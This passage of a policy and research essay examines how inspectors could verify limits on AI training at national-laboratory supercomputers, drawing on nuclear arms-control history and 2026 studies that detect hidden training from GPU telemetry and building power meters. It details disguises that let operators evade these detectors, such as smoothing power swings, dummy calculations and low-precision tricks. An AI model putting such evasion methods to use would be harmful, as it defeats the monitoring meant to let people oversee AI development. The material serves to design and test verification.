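Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that they probably can. Nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Governments also accepted having inspectors physically near secret things. Baker's optimism depends on researchers first developing secure ways to check AI chips without exposing the data and software on them.

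Arms control gives good evidence that governments will admit foreign inspectors to a secret site, but much less evidence that they will let them examine the computers at a laboratory like Livermore. On missile bases, inspectors mostly took simple measurements and compared the weapons they found with the ones the host had declared. They didn't ask what weapons designers were calculating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons, so its inspectors have had no need to examine those countries' design laboratories.

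The usual compromise is managed access, in which the host controls what inspectors see but shows them enough to answer their question. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, allows a host to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computer systems during a challenge inspection. This hides little that inspectors need at a chemical plant, where they are looking for chemicals, but it would hide most of the evidence at a supercomputing centre. Inspectors there could still count the nodes, look for undeclared equipment and trace the network cables, which would help them confirm the machine's capacity.

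The convention also lets inspectors choose at random which parts of a site to see, which would suit a supercomputer better. If a training run occupied half of El Capitan's 11,136 nodes, the chance that ten randomly chosen nodes would all miss it is about one in a thousand. A run of 10^25 FLOP on half the machine would last between 16 and 34 days, so unannounced monthly visits would have a fair chance of arriving while it was under way. The inspectors would still need a way to tell what the chosen nodes were doing without reading their memory, and they would have to reach the machine before the host could stop the run.

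Measuring from outside the building avoids some of these difficulties. Baker describes the network of 300 stations that detects nuclear tests from the vibrations and airborne particles they produce. Governments have also accepted closer measurements. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other's test site, using a cable in the ground near the bomb. They wanted only the size of the explosion, which they could measure without examining the weapon.

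A power meter on the supply line outside Livermore's fence would be a similar arrangement. Like the utility's bills, its total could show that a machine was busy when the laboratory reported it idle. Identifying which program was running would require much more detailed readings, and those might reveal how a weapons code works, such as how long each step takes.

Arms-control specialists have designed a remedy for this called an information barrier, a sealed device that makes the sensitive measurement but displays only a yes or a no. In the late 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices for checking plutonium from warheads. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that the host hasn't rigged it. For a supercomputer, a more basic requirement is that power readings can support a yes or no answer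 about training.

Until such a device exists, governments could limit the size of the machines they keep secret. If training runs above 10^25 FLOP were forbidden, they might agree to leave Venado uninspected, because a run of that size would occupy the whole machine for five months. El Capitan could do the same run in one to two and a half weeks, so it would be too large to exempt from inspection. Washington used the same kind of safeguard in 1987, when it sold India the smaller Cray.

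Baker also found that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range missiles, which mattered more to them. An AI agreement could likewise begin with Frontier, Aurora and Lux and extend to the weapons laboratories later. Until then, the classified machines would be a known gap in the agreement.

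### Would a government need cover?

A government that wanted to train a very large model on a laboratory machine could do so openly. The Energy Department presented Solstice as the largest AI supercomputer in its laboratories and said the machine would train frontier models. No law now forbids this. A government that limited training could exempt its own projects, much as the European Union left military and scientific models out of its AI Act. Openness also attracts staff and company money that a secret project would have to do without.

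Even a government that wanted secrecy could classify the project and decline to answer questions instead of inventing a false story. Livermore, for example, doesn't have to claim that El Capitan is running a climate model, because people already accept that its work is secret. Refusing to answer is also safer than lying, because nobody can later prove a refusal false. Laboratories therefore have almost no reason at present to disguise AI training as science.

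A treaty between rivals would change that. An exemption for American laboratories would have to apply to Chinese ones too, and each side would worry about what the other was training under it. If the two governments refused exemptions, either could exceed the limit only by cheating, and a believable scientific workload would become useful as cover.

Governments have signed nuclear agreements and then broken them. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while it was under inspection. Some of its secret work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre where inspectors regularly visited other buildings. Inspectors would face the same problem at a national laboratory that ran permitted and forbidden programs side by side.

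But Baker's history also suggests that cheaters often avoid inspected sites. The early nonproliferation system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Whether a government hiding an AI training run would also avoid inspected sites depends on how many chips the run needs. At ordinary training speeds, about 370 Nvidia H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in a hundred days. They would fit in a large room and draw roughly half a megawatt. A government that could acquire them unnoticed would have little reason to risk using a supercomputer inspectors already knew about.

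A run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 37,000 H100s and 50 megawatts, which would be much harder to hide in an unknown building. A laboratory machine would then be more attractive, but on Frontier the run would displace so much scientific work that people would notice. So with the machines of the early 2020s, laboratories offered the best cover for smaller runs, which were also the easiest to do elsewhere.

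Solstice would break that pattern if Argonne builds it as announced. It could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two weeks on chips the government bought legitimately, and the run could be hidden among many openly declared AI projects. Good tracking of AI chips would make such a machine even more tempting to anyone trying to cheat, because they could no longer assemble thousands of chips in secret.

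A government that expected a treaty could also train the model it wanted before the treaty took effect, when it would need no cover. Better training methods would eventually make that model obsolete, so the motive to cheat would probably be weak just after signing and grow over the following years. By then, inspectors might have a long record of each laboratory's normal AI work to compare with its declarations.

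## 2026: Experiments in telling training from other work by its power draw

Several proposals for verifying AI agreements assume that instruments could recognize training without the operator's help. In 2026, researchers began to test that assumption against operators who try to hide training. Earlier studies had identified programs by their power draw only where nobody was hiding anything. The new experiments were designed with AI data centres in mind, so they mostly test whether a load is training or inference (running a finished model). An inspector at a national laboratory would need to tell training from simulation, which researchers have studied much less.

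### The rhythm of training, and of simulation

At each step of a large training run, thousands of processors calculate at nearly full power and then mostly wait while the network combines their results. They pause together, so the whole site's power draw dips. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth these swings, shows the draw of an Nvidia H100 processor falling by 80 percent almost instantly. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large jobs in which a data centre's power swung by tens of megawatts. Most of the variation was at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles a second).

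Power companies can detect such cycles from outside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion showed a data-centre cycle of about 0.4 hertz, which people at first mistook for a grid-stability problem.

The rhythm is strong only when many processors work in step. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) compares published power recordings and finds that power swings between 0.2 and 1 hertz made up less than 4 percent of the variation in single servers, but 30 percent in a rack of several servers. Experiments on one processor therefore have to rely on other features of training.

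Many simulations also alternate between calculating and waiting. *Accelerating the Particle-In-Cell code ECsim with OpenACC* (Boella, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a plasma simulation on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo in which GPU use swung between 100 percent and very low levels within each time step. *Power-Capping Metric Evaluation for Improving Energy Efficiency in HPC Applications* (2025) reports similar pauses in LSMS, a program for simulating materials. The GPUs sat idle mostly between rounds of the calculation, while the main processor worked.

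A simulation's power draw could easily rise and fall at the same frequency as that of a training run. A climate model that takes ten-minute steps and simulates a year each day completes 52,560 steps in 86,400 seconds, or about 0.6 a second. With two-minute steps, it would complete three a second at the same pace, which is faster than most training. Scientists choose the time step to suit the problem, so an inspector couldn't rely on frequency alone.

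Other simulations have no steady rhythm in their power draw. *Characterizing GPU Energy Usage in Exascale-Ready Portable Science Applications* (Godoy, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) measured two programs common at large centres. The power draw of Castro, an astrophysics program, varied as the simulation refined its grid around a blast wave. QMCPACK, which calculates the behaviour of electrons from many random samples, staggers its work to keep the GPU busy. These programs might be easy to distinguish from training, so how well the method works could depend on the scientific field.

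### Measurements on single processors and servers

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, including power, temperature and memory use. They took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models. A random-forest classifier labelled each 30-second stretch as training or something else. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, and mislabelled 3.06 percent of the other work as training.

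They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. It detected an average of 95.2 percent of training under kinds of disguise it had not been trained on, excluding disguises that exploited knowledge of its inner workings. Detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent against those. Disguised training on several GPUs at once was easier to catch, at 99.6 percent or more, which is encouraging because any large run needs thousands of GPUs.

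Their explanation for the classifier's success is that training takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, because the program must also work backwards through the model to find out how to change each parameter. An operator can spread out the extra energy use but can't avoid it. That argument doesn't apply to a physics program, which could use any amount of energy.

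The method would also need new hardware at a laboratory, because the readings pass through software that the operator controls and can be trusted only if the chips can protect them from tampering. Rahman and Tajdari tested only single servers with up to eight Nvidia GPUs, and Frontier, El Capitan, Aurora and LineShine don't use Nvidia GPUs.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured power draw without the operator's software, by clamping a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, at ten million readings a second. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for language models it hadn't seen before. Accuracy was still about 95 percent at 38,000 readings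 a second.

Training was easiest to recognize when the program updated the model's parameters. During an update, the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw briefly drops. Many simulations also wait for memory, and some might produce similar dips.

Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. With the same slowdowns, a 25-day run on Frontier would take between 35 and 81 days. For each disguise, they tested a classifier trained on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88 percent under the fourth. Adding a rule that checked for the dip in power draw raised the fourth figure to at least 98 percent. But the rule's threshold came from recordings of the same inference and non-AI work, so a simulation whose power draw also dips might trigger it.

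### A simulated meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every card in Frontier would take 37,888 probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a much simpler arrangement, in which a verifier owns one meter on a site's power supply. They had no measurements from a real site, so they simulated one. Their model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) and is based on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues wrote the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against real power recordings.

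In the simulation, one large job used 90 percent of the AI load, and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The detector had to classify the large job as training or inference. It follows the rhythm in the power draw as it drifts, using a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Looking for a fixed frequency works badly because a run speeds up and slows down as processors overheat or the network gets congested.

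It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and measures the strength of each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz in every piece. It then finds the path through those frequencies with the highest score:

V = (1/N) × [Σ L(k_j, j) − Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)|]

N is the number of pieces, and k_j is the frequency chosen for piece j, counted in steps of a sixteenth of a hertz. L is the strength of that frequency relative to the typical strength in the same piece, on a logarithmic scale. The second sum subtracts a point for every step the chosen frequency moves from one piece to the next. A real rhythm scores well even if it drifts slowly, while random noise scores badly because its strongest frequency keeps jumping.

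Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1 percent of five-minute windows of inference would trigger it. The detector then caught every undisguised training run when the rhythm drifted moderately and 96 percent when it drifted most. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98 percent of steady runs but only 23 percent of moderately drifting ones. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

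The detector also caught at least 95 percent of windows in 43 of the 46 disguised settings. The best disguise hid 73 percent of windows without slowing the processors. However, the model learned less from each calculation, so training it equally well in a small experiment took 93 percent more computation, or 267 percent more with another version. On Frontier, a 93 percent increase would lengthen a run of 10^25 FLOP from 25 days to 48 and require 11 million node-hours instead of 5.7 million, making the run easier to find in the job log.

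Watching for longer improved detection. A test that accumulated evidence over a day caught 87 percent of runs with the best disguise, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run. But most of the runs it missed would have gone undetected no matter how long the verifier watched.

These results apply only partly to a laboratory. Kimpson and colleagues did not test training at less than 20 percent of the load, but a run of 10^24 FLOP could be done in 25 days on a tenth of Frontier. The other jobs in their building were small AI jobs, not simulations. Large but gradual changes in load are less of a worry. *Power-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Center HPC Electricity Cost Optimization* (2025) reports that the total power draw of Frontier's computing nodes ranged from about 2 megawatts to more than 20 in a single month, but the detector largely ignores gradual changes because it compares frequencies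 only within the same 16 seconds.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested three classifiers, each combining several measures of the rhythm, on five loads that do not train a model. All three classified at least 97 percent of each load's recordings as training. One load was a non-AI program that repeated a cycle similar to training, and every recording of it set off an alarm. Faster readings or better software wouldn't solve this, because no detector can separate two programs that produce the same power trace.

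That result shows that non-AI work could be mistaken for training, but the non-AI loop was bound to resemble training because it was the model of training's power draw with softer transitions between high and low power. Real simulations might have shallower dips or less regular steps, and nobody seems to have measured how many would set off the detector.

Equipment meant to protect the grid could also hide the rhythm of training from a power meter. The EasyRider design uses batteries and other components to spread sudden swings in power draw over thirty seconds or more. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps GPUs busy with dummy calculations during pauses. An operator could have ordinary reasons for installing either. Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a second meter between any batteries and the processors.

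### Comparing a program with recordings of declared work

A verifier could instead compare a processor's behaviour with recordings of its approved work, as Scher and Thiergart proposed. In November 2026 Kimpson tested this idea on one H200 processor, using 23.4 hours of recordings of its electric current. The approved work was a small language model processing prompts, generating answers or sitting idle. Software trained on the current patterns of those three activities raised an alarm when the current differed from them for several seconds.

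The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the declared inference on the test day, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, but less than half an hour of that time was inference and the rest was idle, so the true false alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour.

The recordings must cover everything the operator is allowed to run. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the recordings, the monitor flagged all of it, although the same model was doing the work. On undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. That was correct, but a laboratory whose scientists had just installed a new program would set off the same alarm.

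Recording the power draw of LineShine's software might not take long. The machine has more than 220 adapted packages, and four fifteen-minute recordings of each would take about 220 hours, or nine days. Covering every use of a package would be harder, because the same package can solve many problems, with different grids, time steps and numbers of nodes. A single language model needed separate recordings for reading prompts and writing answers, so a simulation package might need dozens. Scientists also keep changing their programs, and each change could make a recording obsolete.

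An unchanged program's power draw may vary from day to day. With a reference made from about four minutes of one session, the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. With recordings from several days, it raised false alarms on only 0.6 percent of the test day's inference windows. Inspectors would also have to make sure that no training took place while they recorded, because Kimpson found that a contaminated reference could make the monitor miss training without raising suspicion. A weather service could probably meet these conditions, but Oak Ridge probably couldn't.

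### Which non-AI programs the studies tested

| Study | Source of the power data | Non-AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | GPU readings, up to 8 GPUs | 185 runs: 65 of scientific calculations such as Fourier transforms and n-body simulation, 36 of cryptocurrency mining, 36 of graphics or video, 34 idle and 14 others |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe, one GPU | 25 workloads: an idle GPU and 24 short routines, including matrix multiplication, Fourier transforms, sorting, copying memory and generating random numbers |
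| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated building | A simulated non-AI loop and a simulated power controller |
| Kimpson | Current probe, one GPU | Matrix multiplication, routines limited by memory speed, and periodic decoys |

None of these studies reports testing a full production simulation of the kind that fills a laboratory supercomputer. The closest is probably the n-body simulation, which calculates the attraction between many objects. Production simulations use Fourier transforms and matrix multiplication, but they switch between routines and exchange data across thousands of processors, so a program that repeats one routine for five seconds has little in common with them.

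The choice of routines also makes the 97 percent figure less relevant to scientific computing. Gargiulo and Kulp name a number format for three of their four matrix-multiplication tests, and all three formats have 16 bits or fewer. Leadership-class machines mostly do double-precision (64-bit) work.

The omission matters because a few programs make up much of the work on some machines. *A Practical Two-Stage Framework for GPU Resource and Power Prediction* (2026) reports that VASP, a program for simulating materials, accounts for more than 20 percent of the workload at NERSC, the Energy Department's computing centre in Berkeley. It describes VASP's power draw as complex and rapidly varying. A detector that mistook VASP for training would be nearly useless at NERSC, even if it correctly identified sorting and video work.

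### Double precision without double-precision hardware

Power draw alone doesn't reveal arithmetic precision, so an inspector can't use the difference in precision to tell training from other work with a similar rhythm. On an H100, Godoy and colleagues measured an average of 192 watts for QMCPACK in double precision and 190 watts for a larger version of the problem in mixed 32- and 64-bit precision. An inspector would need readings from inside the processor that show which arithmetic units are busy.

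Those readings are becoming harder to interpret. Chip makers have focused more on low-precision arithmetic for AI, so programmers have found ways to build double-precision results from it. The Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012, splits each double-precision number into short slices. Low-precision units multiply the slices, and the program adds the products. With L slices for each number, the original version needs L(L + 1)/2 matrix multiplications, so eight slices need 36.

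Low-precision units can be fast enough to make up for the extra work. *High-Performance and Power-Efficient Emulation of Matrix Multiplication using INT8 Matrix Engines* (2025) reports that a newer version of the scheme beat ordinary double precision in both speed and energy efficiency on large problems. In an example from *Emulating DGEMM and ZGEMM with INT8 Matrix Engines on Intel Arc GPUs* (2026), the newer version needed only 15 or 16 multiplications. The processor board drew 120 to 193 watts during emulation and 80 watts during its own double-precision arithmetic, but emulation finished large calculations so much sooner that it used only a twelfth to a quarter of the energy.

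A physics program that uses this method keeps a processor's matrix units busy in low precision, as training does. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) presents a version that does the whole multiplication without any double-precision instructions. An inspector who took an idle double-precision unit as a sign of AI would mistake a physics program using this version for training.

The low-precision format might still help distinguish training from double-precision emulation, because emulation has often used 8-bit whole numbers, while training normally uses floating-point ones. That difference may not last, because *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino and Ozaki, 2026) adapted the newer Ozaki-II scheme to 8-bit floating-point numbers after Nvidia reduced whole-number performance in its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin processors.

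Users of Frontier and El Capitan have less reason to emulate double precision, because those machines are already fast at ordinary double-precision arithmetic. *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) puts the double-precision speed of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell Ultra processor, at only about 1.4 teraflop/s, and its calculations suggest that emulation would be faster for all but small matrices. The problem is therefore more likely to arise on new machines such as Argonne's planned Solstice.

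The strength of this evidence also depends on the science. Emulation speeds up matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in LSMS but little of it in a typical grid-based climate model. An inspector would still have good reason to ask questions if matrix units stayed busy for a month on a job declared as that kind of climate model. The same readings from a materials project would be weak evidence of training. Precision can also lead an inspector to mistake training for other work, as with the materials model on LineShine that was trained in 32-bit arithmetic.

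Number formats also limit what an inspector can learn from total energy use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied 13.5-fold between formats. Even when the inspector knew that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, that work used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation, depending mainly on the data. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules.

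Suppose the declared work uses 42 percent of the processor's capacity. Uncertainty about how much energy that work uses leaves room for hidden operations equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51, or about 0.9 times the processor's full 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about idle power adds another 0.26, for a worst case of about 1.16 times that capacity. The total can exceed 16-bit capacity because the processor does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. In tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity without using more energy than an honest run.

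Re-running the declared work could lower the worst case to 0.34, provided the verifier also knew the processor's clock speed. Several further assumptions about the hidden work and idle power lowered it to 0.059. Purely as an illustration, 0.059 of Frontier's 16-bit peak is still about 2.7 × 10^25 operations a year, more than enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The experiments didn't include double precision, for which energy use can vary even more. On the Intel processor, a double-precision operation used about a hundred times as much energy as an 8-bit one. An inspector would have to know whether a simulation used real or emulated double precision before judging whether its electricity use was reasonable.

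### A year of false alarms at one centre

A year contains 105,120 five-minute windows. Suppose a centre did no training all year and the simulated detector's 1 percent false-alarm rate applied to it. One meter would then raise about 1,050 false alarms, or nearly three a day, so inspectors couldn't treat each alarm as evidence of cheating.

Combining windows would solve this problem if the errors were random. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a test applied to each day's data would wrongly flag the centre about once every three years.

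But simulations with a training-like rhythm would cause systematic errors. Suppose such programs ran for a tenth of the year, and the detector flagged 97 percent of their windows, as it might if they closely resembled the simulated loop. They would cause about 10,200 alarms, and the other windows would add about 950, for a total of more than 11,000 a year, or about thirty a day. Watching for longer would make matters worse, because a day-long test would assign a higher and higher probability that an ordinary simulation was training.

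Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for interference from their equipment. They point out that an operator who knew the list could imitate one of its rhythms. The list would also need constant revision at a laboratory, because scientists can change a program's rhythm by choosing a different time step.

The job log would make 11,000 alarms more manageable because most would come from a few long projects, so inspectors might have twenty or thirty programs to investigate. They could ask each team how long a time step takes and compare the answer with the rhythm in the power readings. A match would prove little by itself, but inspectors could re-run part of the simulation to see whether it produced the same rhythm. Choosing which projects to examine is a more realistic use for the detector than proving a violation.

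### The experiment nobody has published

Existing power recordings can't show how often simulations would be mistaken for training. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) and *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) provide detailed recordings, but only of AI work. Laboratory records cover real science, but their readings are too infrequent to detect a rhythm near one hertz, which requires at least two readings a second. *Exploring the Frontiers of Energy Efficiency using Power Management at System Scale* (2024) uses Frontier readings taken every 15 seconds, and Summit's sensors recorded once a second.

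The missing experiment is to run real simulation programs and real training on the same multi-node machine and measure the power with one external meter. A hundred or more nodes would be a reasonable start. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes a test in which 128 Frontier nodes switched between working and idling together, so coordinated power tests on that scale are feasible. It also reports that averaging in the processors' own sensors blurred one-second phases, which is a good reason to use a separate meter. Twenty readings a second would match the rate in the simulated study.

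The scientific programs should include VASP, QMCPACK, Castro, ECsim, LSMS and at least one climate model, each run with several problems and time steps. Some should run in both ordinary and emulated double precision. The training runs should include a language model and a weather model like AERIS, since a laboratory might be allowed to train only the weather model. Each training run should have the nodes to itself at first and then share them with simulations, until training is only a tenth of the load.

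The people analysing the meter readings should not know the schedule. They should also test the detector on programs entirely absent from its training data, because a detector that recognizes VASP only after being trained on VASP would fail whenever a scientist ran a new program.

If 3,000 independent five-minute windows of simulation produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.1 percent. Running them would take 250 hours on 128 nodes, or 32,000 node-hours, which is within the usual size of a discretionary award at Oak Ridge. But windows from the same program are not independent, so the number of programs tested matters more. Even if thirty different programs produced no false alarms, as many as one in ten of the centre's programs could still look like training.

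Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many GPUs with an external meter but don't yet have the equipment. A national laboratory already has the machine, the programs and the people who understand them. It could also run the test on its weapons codes and release only the number of false alarms, though a foreign verifier would have to trust that count.
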